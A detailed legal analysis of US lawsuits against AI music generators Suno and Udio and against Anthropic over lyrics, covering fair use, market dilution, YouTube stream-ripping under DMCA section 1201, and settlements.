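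Causation is another difficulty, because the harm has to come from Suno's use of the labels' recordings, not just from the existence of AI music. If Suno could have built an equally popular generator from licensed or public-domain music, just as many AI tracks would have reached the streaming services anyway. The labels allege that Suno could not have made convincing music without the most popular recordings. Suno says its newest model, v6, uses only licensed music. If that is true and v6 is as good as the earlier models, it could help Suno answer the allegation.

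The labels' most immediate problem is the public statements of Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer. On 6 March 2026 he told investors that "we are seeing no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". He said people were uploading about 60,000 AI tracks a day, but that these made up less than 0.5 per cent of what actual consumers listened to. Four days later he told a conference in London that commentators had greatly exaggerated the risk on the basis of a few anecdotes.

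Suno's lawyer read the remarks aloud at a hearing on 12 March. Universal called them irrelevant and asked Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson to bar Suno from seeking evidence about them and the data behind them. He refused. An executive reassuring investors is talking about whether an effect is large enough to matter to a huge company's revenue, so the article goes too far in suggesting that Nash may have conceded that the theory is baseless. A loss too small for Universal's shareholders to notice could still hurt a new artist, and the fourth factor also covers a work's *potential* market.

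Nash's figure measures listening by real people, so it excludes streams that fraudsters generate with bots. Those streams can also take money from the pool if the service fails to detect them. Streaming fraud is another topic Suno wants to question Apple about. If fraud explains much of the AI listening, Suno could blame the fraudsters for the loss, while the labels could reply that Suno's generator gives fraudsters an endless supply of tracks.

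Nash's remarks are still damaging because he also spoke about the future. He argued that the market was already saturated with AI uploads and that listeners were ignoring them. According to PayAuthors, the labels have since cited a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI tracks made up more than half of its new uploads in July 2026. That figure measures uploads, but dilution of royalties depends on how much people listen to AI tracks. The labels will need figures showing that AI tracks have begun to take a noticeable share of streams, or experts who can explain why they soon will.

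### From 560 recordings to more than 60,000

Once the labels had access to Suno's training data, they searched it for their recordings using Audible Magic, an audio-fingerprinting service. A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording's sound that software can compare with other files. Fingerprinting can distinguish Chuck Berry's recording of "Johnny B. Goode" from a cover version, so this evidence avoids the weakness Suno had identified in the output tests.

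On 21 May 2026 Universal and Sony asked to add 61,026 of the matches to their lawsuit, more than a hundred times the original number. Music Business Worldwide reported that they told the court this was "only a small fraction" of what their experts had found. Suno accused them of following a standard tactic of suing over a few representative works, waiting through years of discovery and then enlarging the list at the last moment. It said it was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use. The labels blamed the delay on Suno's refusal to hand over its data.

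Both sides also had a financial motive. Suno could owe up to $150,000 in damages for each recording, so a longer list would put it under much more pressure to settle. The number of recordings matters less to the fair use question, since Suno acquired and used them in broadly the same way.

Saylor issued two orders on 18 August 2026. He allowed the labels to add their claim about bypassing YouTube's protection but refused to let them add the recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. Fact discovery was nearly over, and summary judgment motions on fair use were approaching. According to *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright cases, he found neither option attractive but thought a parallel lawsuit would be less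 bad than adding the recordings to this one.

Universal, Sony and nine Sony affiliates brought the second lawsuit on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add. It went to Saylor too. The labels make the same claims as in the amended first case but also attack Suno's v6 models, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train them on unlicensed music, as Campbell reported. Suno's reply of 20 October repeated its admission about YT-DLP and its main defences, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

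On 30 October Suno asked Saylor to pause the second case until he has ruled on summary judgment in the first. According to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026), Suno says the two cases share the same claims, facts and defences, so the first may settle whether training was fair use, whether market dilution counts as harm and whether the law against bypassing access controls covers YouTube's cipher. Suno also points out that in August Saylor mentioned the possibility of a pause. No ruling on the request had been reported by early December 2026.

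A pause seems sensible for the older models, because checking who owns 60,202 recordings would be wasted effort if copying them turns out to have been lawful. It makes less sense for v6, because the first case is about Suno's earlier models, and a ruling on those might not resolve whether Suno trained v6 in the way the labels allege.

### The schedule

Saylor also changed the timetable for the first case on 30 October. Fact discovery on the YouTube claim was to end on 20 November 2026, initial expert reports are due on 28 January 2027, and the parties have until 22 June 2027 to file dispositive motions, such as motions for summary judgment. No further change had been reported by early December.

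ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025) gave the deadline as 14 August 2026. Later extensions moved it to 8 January 2027, then 9 April and finally 22 June. Suno had opposed the extra recordings partly because they would delay a ruling on fair use, but even without the recordings, the extensions have delayed that ruling by at least ten months.

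ChatGPT Is Eating the World notes that the Suno case was once next in line for an American ruling on fair use in AI training, but that the extensions put it behind several others. Saylor may therefore have more decisions about generative AI to draw on than the Munich judges had. If one of those cases reaches the Supreme Court first, the Court's ruling would bind him.

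## Sony v. Udio in New York and the ripping of audio from YouTube

The case against Udio began on 24 June 2024 and was nearly identical to the one against Suno. The same three major labels sued over the copying of their recordings for training, and Udio also relied on fair use. The Udio case is now the smaller one, with only Sony and 333 recordings left, but it produced the first ruling in either case on whether taking audio from YouTube broke the American ban on bypassing digital locks. The labels could win that claim against both companies even if the training was fair use.

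### Only Sony is left

Former Google DeepMind researchers launched Udio on 10 April 2024. Fifteen days later the labels demanded a list of everything it had trained on, and Udio refused, according to Sony's second complaint. Universal dropped its claims on 5 November 2025 and Warner on 25 November, after agreeing to licensing deals. That left Sony and two of its subsidiaries, Arista Music and Arista Records, as the plaintiffs.

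In 2024 Udio said only that its training data had "presumably included" recordings the labels owned. On 29 April 2026, in its *Answer of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc. to First Amended Complaint* (2026), it admitted taking audio from YouTube for training and acquiring some of its training data with yt-dlp. It denies breaking the law and says it doesn't know how YouTube designed its protection. The word "some" could matter because the claim about digital locks covers only recordings that came from YouTube. Sony alleges that many of the recordings, "if not all", came from there.

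### From 333 recordings to 30,117 more

Udio opened its training data to inspection on 20 March 2025, in secured rooms at its lawyers' office. Sony's side used Audible Magic, the fingerprinting service that also searched Suno's data, and found hundreds of thousands of files that matched recordings belonging to Sony or its affiliates. On 22 May 2026 Sony asked to add 30,442 recordings to the lawsuit.

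Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused on 29 June to let Sony add more than 30,000 recordings to the case. *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) quotes him as writing that adding so many works near the end of document discovery would require "substantial additional production and review". In another passage, which Udio's law firm Latham & Watkins has reproduced, he said the addition would harm Udio by "delaying the resolution of the legal questions" central to the case. Judge Saylor made a similar ruling in the Suno case seven weeks later.

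Hellerstein also said that Sony was entitled to sue over all its works, though not necessarily in this lawsuit. On 20 July Sony and nine affiliated labels filed a second lawsuit over 30,117 recordings, 325 fewer than they had tried to add to the first. At $150,000 per recording, Udio could owe at most about $50 million for infringement in the first case and $4.5 billion in the second.

Udio answered on 27 August that any infringement was innocent, which could reduce the second figure to about $6 million, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Udio continues to argue that its AI training was 'quintessential fair use'*. Udio also said it didn't know whether Sony's Audible Magic results were right. That position will be hard to maintain, since Udio holds the training data and has a partnership with Audible Magic to stop users uploading music they don't own.

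Beyond the training itself, Sony alleges in the second case that Udio never deleted the recordings and keeps them as a permanent library for building new models and products. This looks like an attempt to use *Bartz*, in which Judge Alsup accepted the training as fair use but not Anthropic's library of pirated books. Sony also alleges that Udio's models have "indelibly memorized" the recordings, which is close to what GEMA proved about six songs in Munich. But Sony's case doesn't depend on memorisation, because Sony says Udio infringed as soon as it copied the recordings.

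Document production in the first case was due to close on 25 August 2026, and Music Business Worldwide expected both sides to seek summary judgment on fair use after that. No date for those motions had been reported by early December. The parties were still exchanging evidence then, and Udio has until 18 December to hand over a sample of its prompt and output logs. Hellerstein could still rule on fair use before Saylor does.

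### Two kinds of digital lock

On 6 October 2025 the labels added a claim against Udio under section 1201 of Title 17, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The section distinguishes between access controls, which stop people from reading, watching or hearing a work without authorisation, and copy controls, which stop people from copying a work but not from reading, watching or hearing it.

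| Type of lock | Bypassing it | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control, such as a password on a website for paying customers | Banned by § 1201(a)(1) | Banned by § 1201(a)(2) |
| Copy control, such as a block on copying an e-book after download | Not banned | Banned by § 1201(b)(1) |

The labels accuse Udio of using yt-dlp, not of supplying it to others. Udio may have broken the law each time it bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher if the cipher is an access control. If it is only a copy control, the claim fails, although the copies may still infringe copyright.

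Congress left the gap in the table deliberately. The Copyright Office explained in 1998 that the law does not ban people from bypassing a lock that only prevents copying, because copying a work may be fair use. Udio's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025) relies heavily on this history. It points out that the record companies' trade association pressed for tougher rules in the 1990s before endorsing the compromise. The association's chief executive told Congress in 1997 that most of the industry thought the provisions should have gone further.

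The labels prefer a Senate report's explanation that Congress didn't need another ban because copyright law already prohibited infringing copies. This doesn't help them much, because if Congress meant to leave copying to ordinary copyright law, it also left it to that law's defences, including fair use. Neither explanation, however, settles which kind of lock the cipher is.

### Can a lock control access to a video anyone can watch?

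Under the statute, a measure "effectively controls access" if, in normal operation, people can reach the work only by applying some information, process or treatment that the copyright owner has authorised.

Udio argues that nothing controls access to the music on YouTube, because anyone can play it without a password or a payment. The cipher hides the address of the media file, but Udio says this doesn't matter because copyright protects the work, meaning the music itself, and not a particular file on YouTube's servers. Udio cited *Hattler v. Ashton*, a 2017 decision in which a California federal court dismissed a similar claim over works that the defendants had downloaded from streaming websites.

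Udio could also use the labels' own words against them. Their October 2025 complaint said that YouTube's measures protect against "unauthorized downloading and copying", which sounds like a copy control. In its second lawsuit, Sony changed the wording to "unauthorized access to and copying of" the recordings and added that the cipher exists "to control access". The technology is the same, so the new wording shouldn't affect the outcome once a judge has evidence of how it works.

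The labels replied in UMG Recordings' *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion* (2025) that Congress wrote "controls", not "prevents", and that a lock can control access by setting conditions on it. They said the cipher keeps people inside YouTube's player, where they see advertisements, cannot get round regional and age restrictions, and cannot play videos offline unless they subscribe. They also argued that one lock can control both access and copying.

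Their best support comes from cases about DVDs. Film studios encrypt their discs and give the decryption keys only to makers of licensed players. In *Disney v. VidAngel*, VidAngel had bought discs, removed the encryption with other software and copied the films to its servers. It argued that the studios let buyers watch the films and objected only to the copying. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against VidAngel in 2017 because permission to watch a disc on a licensed player was not permission to decrypt it by other means.

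The labels' other reply to Udio's point about the work is weaker. They said that a music video and its sound recording are separate works, and that YouTube offers the public only the video. But anyone who plays the video hears the recording, so the public seems to have access to it too.

### The rulings of April and August 2026

Both American judges let the claim go ahead, and neither found that anyone had broken the law. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, issued on 15 April, Hellerstein (2026) held that the labels had plausibly alleged that YouTube's technology controls access and that Udio circumvented it. Udio had argued that this technology differs from DVD encryption. Hellerstein replied that the complaint did not include enough detail about the technology for him to classify it. He left Udio free to repeat its arguments once the parties had evidence.

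The labels asked to add the same claim against Suno in Massachusetts, and the court ruled on 18 August. Like Hellerstein, Saylor (2026) had to assume the labels' allegations were true, but he analyzed the law in much more detail in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*.

Suno relied on *Lexmark v. Static Control*, a 2004 case about printers. Lexmark's printers checked that a toner cartridge was genuine before they would run, and the company claimed that this check controlled access to the software inside. The appeals court disagreed, because anyone who bought a printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door has no lock. Suno argued that access to the content on YouTube is similarly open.

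Saylor thought the comparison failed if the labels had described YouTube correctly. They allege that an encrypted address leads to the media file, and that the player on the public page plays that file. He inferred that the player must decrypt the address first. If so, YouTube's player gets every viewer past the encryption, and it would not matter that viewing is free. Saylor wrote that, on Suno's reasoning, encryption would stop being an access control if studios gave away a licensed player with every DVD.

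This fits the wording of the statute well, since the definition concerns the process needed to reach a work, not whether people have to pay or log in. But if a website can turn a copy control into an access control by having its own player decode each file's address, most streaming services could probably do the same. People who wanted to copy something for a lawful purpose could then lose most of the freedom that Congress meant to preserve when it chose not to ban bypassing copy controls. An appeals court might read "access" more narrowly for that reason.

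The labels also have to show what yt-dlp does. Saylor noted that using an authorised process without permission is not circumvention. In *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, a company got into a competitor's website with a password issued to somebody else. The court held that the company had not bypassed the website's protection, because the password was valid. Saylor said yt-dlp might similarly use a key that YouTube issues, or it might bypass the cipher altogether or do something in between.

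If, for example, YouTube sends every visitor's browser the instructions for decoding the address, and yt-dlp follows the same instructions, Udio and Suno could compare this to the borrowed password. The labels could compare it to *VidAngel* and argue that YouTube intends the instructions only for its own player. The outcome may depend on such details, but the labels describe yt-dlp only in general terms, as a tool that deciphers the cipher. Fact discovery on this claim in the Suno case was due to end in November, so both sides should now have the evidence to argue about these details.

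A third ruling supports the same conclusion. Slashdot reports that Magistrate Judge Virginia DeMarchi in California refused to dismiss a similar claim in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two online video creators, and treated the cipher as an access control even though the public can watch the videos freely. The defendants said they had used no ripping tool and that screen recording could explain the copied footage. Udio and Suno have both admitted using yt-dlp, a ripping tool, so they can't make the same argument.

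### Why the claim could survive a fair use ruling

On the first page of its 2025 motion, Udio described the ban on circumvention as one "to which fair use is presumptively not a defense", and accused the labels of adding the claim to get round the favourable rulings in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. Udio has not claimed that fair use excuses circumvention, but it used fair use as a reason to interpret the ban narrowly. A critic who wants to quote ten seconds of a music video, for example, has to copy them first, and a right to make that copy is little use if obtaining it is illegal.

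The labels replied that infringement and circumvention are separate wrongs. Section 1201 preserves fair use as a defence "to copyright infringement" but does not expressly make it a defence to bypassing a digital lock. In an earlier DVD case, *Universal v. Corley*, a federal appeals court wrote that fair use "has never been held to be a guarantee of access" by the user's preferred method. Congress also let the Library of Congress exempt particular groups of users from the ban every three years, and the Library has done so for purposes such as captioning films for disabled students and repairing devices. The labels suggested that Udio ask for an exemption, though one granted now would presumably not cover recordings it has already downloaded.

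The labels probably have the better argument on this point, though neither Hellerstein nor Saylor had to decide it to let the claim proceed. The four fair use factors concern what a defendant did with a work and how that affected the market. If section 1201(a) applies, Udio broke the law when it bypassed the cipher, before it trained any model. The labels accept that if Udio had bought the recordings, the case would be about fair use alone.

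A judge could therefore hold that training on Sony's recordings was fair use and still order Udio to pay for how it obtained them. Sony is asking for up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings*. If each of the 30,117 recordings counts as one act, the maximum is about $75 million. That is less than 2 per cent of the $4.5 billion at stake for infringement, but still a large sum for a start-up. Conversely, if the cipher is only a copy control and the training was not fair use, Sony would lose the circumvention claim and win the more valuable infringement claim.

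Udio and Suno also argue, against this claim only, that the labels cannot sue because they are not "person[s] injured" by the circumvention, presumably because YouTube owns the cipher. However, YouTube shares advertising revenue with the labels, and the cipher helps to keep listeners on YouTube, where they see the advertisements. Circumvention in general could therefore plausibly injure the labels, although a company that downloads each song once for training avoids very few advertisements.

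### Yout v. RIAA

An appeals court has been considering a closely related question for years. The website Yout turns a YouTube address into an MP3 file. After the RIAA, the record companies' trade association, had Google remove links to Yout from its search results, Yout sued in Connecticut for a declaration that its service was legal, and lost in 2022. The judge reasoned, much as the labels do now, that a measure can control access without preventing it, and that the cipher restrains people from reaching the files and downloading them.

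Yout appealed to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut and New York. The court heard the case on 5 February 2024, and one judge spoke of its "big stakes", Law360 reported. In late 2025 Suno and Udio tried to join the argument on Yout's side, and Yout told the court that their criticism of the ruling was "precisely right", according to Complete Music Update's *Stream-ripper Yout says Suno and Udio have criticism "precisely right" over ruling* (2025). In April 2026 Yout and the RIAA were arguing over whether a new Supreme Court decision affected the appeal, according to TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees*. No decision in the appeal had been reported by early December.

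A ruling would bind Hellerstein, who has said that the parties may bring it to him. Saylor's court is in the First Circuit, so he would not have to follow the ruling, but he would probably give it weight because neither the First Circuit nor the Supreme Court has interpreted the ban.

The Second Circuit's ruling might not settle whether YouTube's cipher controls access or copying. Yout supplies a tool, and the law bans supplying tools to circumvent either kind of control. Udio argues that the Connecticut judge therefore did not need to decide which kind the cipher was. The labels answer that he did decide it, after studying the meaning of "controls access". The Second Circuit could rule against Yout without deciding, and Udio could then still argue that it had only used a tool to bypass a copy control. A ruling for Yout would be more decisive if the court held that the cipher does not control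 access, or that software like Yout's does not circumvent it.

### The finding in Munich

The Munich court found that Suno had unlawfully bypassed the cipher, which neither American judge was willing to find on the pleadings. The bypass was one of the court's two grounds for refusing the text-and-data-mining exception. The finding was fairly straightforward under German law because Section 95a of the German Copyright Act covers both locks that prevent copying and locks that prevent access, so it didn't matter which kind the cipher was.

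The Munich court's conclusion that Suno had also broken the American ban is less secure, because eighteen days later Saylor wrote that deciding this required evidence about how YouTube's player and yt-dlp work. An American judge may eventually agree with the Munich court after seeing that evidence.

The uncertainty also lends some support to Suno's claim that it made an honest mistake about the law. American trial courts had already disagreed by the time Suno downloaded GEMA's six songs. The judge in *Hattler* had accepted a similar argument about streaming websites, and the judge in *Yout* had rejected it for YouTube itself. Suno took a legal risk by relying on the first ruling, but taking that risk doesn't mean it knew it was breaking the law.

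## American lawsuits over compositions and outputs

The major labels' cases differ from GEMA's because American law applies to them and because the labels own recordings instead of songs. According to *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges To AI Music Suits*, Udio has pointed out that the owners of the song "My Way" are not suing it, and Suno has made the same point about "Johnny B. Goode". Other American plaintiffs own compositions and complain about outputs as well as training. Their cases are a better guide to how GEMA's claim would fare under American law, but none has yet produced a ruling on infringement or fair use.

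| Case | Works | Rights | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Justice v. Suno* | Independent artists' songs | Compositions and recordings | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss in August |
| *Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno* | 859 songs | Compositions, plus Presley's voice and likeness | Filed in November |
| *Eight Mile Style v. Suno* | 269 Eminem songs, later 108 more | Compositions | Filed and amended in November |
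| *Concord v. Anthropic*, first case | Lyrics of 499 songs | Compositions | Fair use argued in October, no ruling reported |
| *Concord v. Anthropic*, second case | Lyrics of over 20,000 songs | Compositions | Dismissed in November, but the publishers may amend |

### Justice v. Suno

Tony Justice is a country singer and full-time truck driver whose song "Last of the Cowboys" has more than 8 million streams. He and his label, 5th Wheel Records, sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2025. They want to represent all independent artists, songwriters and producers whose music has been on streaming services since January 2021.

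Their original complaint concerned eight works, which Suno treated as sound recordings. Suno (2025) asked Judge Saylor to dismiss the part about outputs, arguing that Justice had not identified any output that resembled one of the eight works. It also argued that even a perfect soundalike would not infringe a recording, because section 114(b) allows imitations made of new sounds.

Justice answered the second objection by relying on the compositions too. His *First Amended Complaint* (2025) added his publishing company, My Heartland Publishing, as a plaintiff and stressed that the plaintiffs own the copyrights in both the recordings and the compositions. If Suno's model repeats the melody of his "18 Gears to Life" with entirely new sounds, he can now object as the owner of the composition.

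He had no such answer to the first objection, because the amended complaint still contains no output that copies a Justice song. It has about 100 examples that resemble other people's music, including the labels' "Johnny B. Goode" tests and several producer tags. One user asked for a Memphis hip-hop track without naming anybody, and the result allegedly opened with a child's voice saying "Zaytoven", as in the producer Zaytoven's own tag. In another set of ten outputs, seven reproduced the stutter in the tag "Daytrip took it to ten".

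Saylor let the output claim proceed on 20 August 2026, three weeks after the Munich judgment. He wrote that "there is no categorical requirement" to produce the infringing work at this stage, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. According to *Justice v. Suno, Inc*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he relied on the examples and on Justice's allegations that Suno designed its model to mirror the songs it trained on and that Suno's chief executive has said the model can replicate real artists' vocals and songs. Saylor thought it plausible that such a model had also produced something substantially similar to the plaintiffs' work.

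Suno objected that its generator is open to the public, so Justice could have looked for such outputs himself. Saylor replied that what the plaintiffs can generate now is a separate issue from what the tool has ever generated. The distinction is reasonable because Suno has since added filters and released new models. If copies of Justice's songs exist, they are more likely to be found in Suno's records than in new tests.

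The inference from famous songs to obscure ones is much weaker. The forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) points out in *Another Suno Case Without a "Song B" In It* that "Johnny B. Goode" exists online in countless covers, karaoke tracks and lesson videos, with the song going the same way in each. An independent country record may have only one version. McBrearty therefore doubts that a model is likely to have memorised obscure songs just because it has memorised famous ones.

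The Munich judges would not have accepted Justice's evidence as proof. They found memorisation of each song from outputs that matched it, and rejected GEMA's attempt to support its making-available claim with outputs of other songs. But GEMA had to prove its case, whereas Justice only had to describe a plausible one. He will face a burden similar to GEMA's at summary judgment or trial.

The need for song-by-song evidence could also be a problem for the class action. Suno trained on every artist's music in much the same way, so one ruling on training could apply to thousands of artists. But a ruling that an output copied one artist's song would do little to establish whether other outputs copied anyone else's.

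Saylor also let the claim that Suno unlawfully bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher proceed, following his decision in the labels' case two days earlier. He dismissed only a claim under the Tennessee Consumer Protection Act. The plaintiffs said they had cited the statute by mistake and meant to plead unfair competition under Tennessee's common law. Saylor told them they could not change their complaint in a reply to a motion and had waived any objection by not answering Suno's arguments.

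That dismissal matters most to artists who never registered their copyrights. Justice had put them in a separate subclass that relied on Tennessee law instead of federal copyright claims. Unless he amends the complaint again, these artists seem to have at most the circumvention claim left.

### The songs of Elvis Presley and Eminem

On 6 November 2026, two groups of rights holders represented by the same lawyers sued Suno in the Northern District of California. Hetzscholdt's *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (2026) analyzes both complaints in detail. He credits the analysis to ChatGPT, so its details may be unreliable.

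Elvis Presley Enterprises, which controls Presley's name, image and voice, is suing Suno together with music publishers, trusts and individual owners. Their list of 859 compositions goes well beyond Presley's repertoire and includes Chubby Checker's "Let's Twist Again". The other plaintiffs are Eight Mile Style and Martin Affiliated, which own rights in 269 compositions associated with Eminem. Eminem is not suing, although *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reported that he was. Both groups accuse Suno of copying the compositions in training and in outputs, bypassing technical protection and removing copyright information.

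Eight Mile Style added 108 songs later that month but left its demand at $47.7 million, according to Klein (2026) in *Eight Mile Style Adds 108 Tracks to Suno Suit, Calls Denials 'False'*. That is the maximum for the original 269 songs, at $150,000 each for infringement, $25,000 for removing copyright information and $2,500 for circumvention, so it doesn't seem to include the new songs.

The most prominent allegation about outputs concerns Presley's voice. According to the Korean news report *엘비스 측 "수노 이름 차단은 명백한 허위"…가사에 이름만 넣어도 목소리 복제된다* (송, 2026), his representatives say users can get a song in a voice like his just by entering lyrics that contain his name. They call Suno's assurance that it blocks artists' names plainly false. Eight Mile Style also accuses Suno of taking Eminem's voice but makes no separate claim over it. Klein reads the allegation as evidence of what Suno trained on.

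Copyright in a composition or recording does not cover an imitated voice, so Presley's representatives rely on Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people's voices against unauthorised simulation, and on the state's older right of publicity. In Illinois, a group led by the songwriter David Woulard is suing Suno and Udio under the state's biometric privacy and publicity laws.

One part of the ELVIS Act applies to makers of technology whose primary purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness, so Suno could not avoid liability under it by saying that the user made the track. But Suno's generator makes every kind of music, and Presley's representatives will struggle to show that imitating him is its primary purpose. Their claims over the use and distribution of the simulated voice look more promising. Suno may respond that federal copyright law overrides those claims.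 It also made that argument in *Justice*, where Saylor did not have to decide it.

GEMA could not have won its case with the voice evidence either. A new tune sung in an imitation of Elvis Presley's voice suggests that Suno trained on his recordings, but it copies none of the 859 compositions. The publishers need tracks with recognisable melodies or lyrics for the output part of their copyright claim.

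The distinction is a particular problem for claims over Eminem's songs, because words make up so much of a rap song. GEMA sued only over music, and the Munich judges reasoned that a user who enters lyrics leaves the melody and harmony to the model. A user who pastes in an Eminem verse has supplied much of what Eight Mile Style owns. The publisher would have a stronger case if Suno added a recognisable backing track or rhythmic delivery, or produced Eminem's lyrics without the user entering them.

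The choice of right also seems deliberate in a third California case, which Round Hill Music filed against Suno on 17 August. Round Hill owns or controls 14,364 compositions and 16,873 recordings, but the exhibit to its complaint lists 500 compositions, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Round Hill sues Suno and Anthropic for up to $1bn apiece*. A company with both rights has good reason to emphasize its compositions, because copyright in a composition also covers soundalikes.

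### Concord v. Anthropic: who causes an infringing output?

In the most advanced American case over compositions, eight music publishers, including Concord, ABKCO and companies in the Universal group, are suing Anthropic in California over song lyrics that it used to train its chatbot, Claude. Both sides have asked Judge Eumi Lee for summary judgment.

The publishers say that Anthropic copied the lyrics of all 499 songs in the case, and that Claude then gave users the original lyrics, distorted versions of them, and new lyrics that serve as substitutes. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), the publishers distinguish *Bartz* and *Kadrey* on the ground that the authors in those cases had shown no infringing outputs. The Munich judges distinguished the two decisions in the same way.

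Anthropic answers that the person who prompts Claude is the infringer. It adds that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in evidence, and that the company has long used safeguards against reproducing lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

This argument relies on a requirement that American judges call volitional conduct, under which a defendant infringes directly only if it does something itself that causes the copy. The owner of a photocopier, for instance, does not usually infringe when a customer copies a book on it. The publishers reply that Anthropic's safeguards prove it controls what Claude produces and therefore acts with volition, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026).

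The publishers' reply is not very convincing by itself. A video website doesn't become the uploader of pirated videos because it can block them. It would also be odd if a developer became more liable by trying to prevent infringement. The publishers have a better argument based on where the words come from. The photocopier's customer brings the book, but Claude's user may supply only a song title, and the lyrics come from a model that Anthropic trained on them.

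The Munich court held Suno responsible for its outputs because simple, open-ended prompts had left the specific content to the model. On that reasoning, Anthropic would probably be responsible for lyrics that a user requested from Claude by title. An American judge who asks who caused the copy could reach a different result, because a request for the words of a named song has only one correct answer, so the user has chosen exactly what Claude should copy. GEMA's prompts also named the songs, but they asked for a new track in a broad style, which makes it harder to say that the user ordered a copy of the melody.

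The outputs that the publishers' agents prompted may not infringe, because a copyright owner who asks for a copy of its own work may have authorised that copy. Those outputs could still be evidence of what Claude can do, which may be all the publishers need for their argument about training. Examples from ordinary users would be stronger evidence of infringing outputs.

The publishers have also dropped their fallback claims, which accused Anthropic of contributory infringement (knowingly helping users to infringe) and vicarious infringement (profiting from infringement it could have stopped). Lee dismissed both claims in March 2025, as TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* reported, but let improved versions proceed that October, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic says the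 publishers dropped them the night before it filed its brief in April 2026. If Lee now decides that users cause the outputs, the publishers will probably lose their claims over outputs entirely.

The publishers argue that Anthropic had no justification for copying their lyrics for training, since Anthropic says it has no particular need for them. The Munich judges made the same argument about Suno and the six songs, and the argument is no stronger here. Anthropic quotes Universal's statement to investors that AI was not materially diluting royalties, which Suno has also used against the labels.

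Lee heard the motions on 21 October 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she seemed open to the fair use defence and suggested that it might cover "mash-up" lyrics. At another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No ruling had been reported by early December.

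Unlike the Munich court, Lee is interested in categories of output. In Munich, Suno could not plead fair use for its outputs because German law governed them, and a single recognisable creative element was enough to infringe. Lee might hold that a full copy of a lyric infringes, that a mash-up with a few borrowed lines is fair use, and that an entirely new lyric matters only if it dilutes the market.

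Several of the same publishers have a second, separate case against Anthropic. Concord Music Group (2026) and others filed it in January over more than 20,000 songs, and also named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a defendant. On 4 November a judge dismissed their claims but allowed them to amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. That ruling does not decide the claims over the 499 songs before Lee. Publishers belonging to Warner and Sony had also sued Anthropic separately by the start of September, alleging that it took lyrics and sheet music from pirate libraries and licensed lyrics websites, as Fortune (2026) reported.

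### The closest counterpart to the Munich judgment

A judgment on the copyright claims in the Elvis case would come closest to the German one. Suno is the defendant in both cases, and the publishers own compositions with melodies that listeners would recognise in a new recording. They also object to both the training and the outputs. If they present outputs that closely match their songs, the remaining differences from GEMA's case would come largely from American law. The plaintiffs in *Justice* have not presented such outputs so far, and Eminem's songs raise the problem of the lyrics.

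An American judge could also agree with the Munich court that the model itself contains songs. Justice alleges that Suno's model retains "memorized representations" of his music, and he quotes the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report in support. The Office reasoned that if a model can generate a close copy of a training work without the prompt supplying the expression, the work must exist in the model's weights in some form. It saw "a strong argument" that copying those weights can infringe. The Munich judges used almost the same reasoning. The Office's opinion does not bind American courts, however.

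The Elvis case is likely to take years. In the labels' case against Suno, the deadline for summary judgment motions falls three years after the complaint. Lee's ruling in the first *Concord* case should come much sooner, and could show whether an American judge accepts the Munich court's central step of counting infringing outputs against the training.

Lee's fair use ruling will be an imperfect test for Suno. The case concerns lyrics, so it resembles GEMA's earlier victory over OpenAI more than its victory over Suno. Claude also has many uses unrelated to songs, which makes it easier to argue that its training is transformative. If Lee nevertheless rejects fair use because Claude reproduces lyrics, Suno's position will look weaker. If she accepts it, songwriters can still argue that a music generator competes with them far more directly than a chatbot does.

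## The settlements with Udio

Universal and Warner dropped their claims against Udio in November 2025, after signing deals under which Udio is changing from an open song generator to a closed service for fans. Users almost immediately lost the ability to download their songs. The licensed replacement was due in 2026, but there were no reports of a launch by early December.

### What the companies agreed

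Universal announced its deal on 29 October 2025 and called it a "compensatory legal settlement" (Universal Music Group, 2025), so Udio evidently paid something for its past copying, but neither company disclosed how much. Universal also licensed its recorded music and its publishing catalogue to Udio. It had sued only over recordings, but new tracks may also reuse the melodies of songs it publishes.

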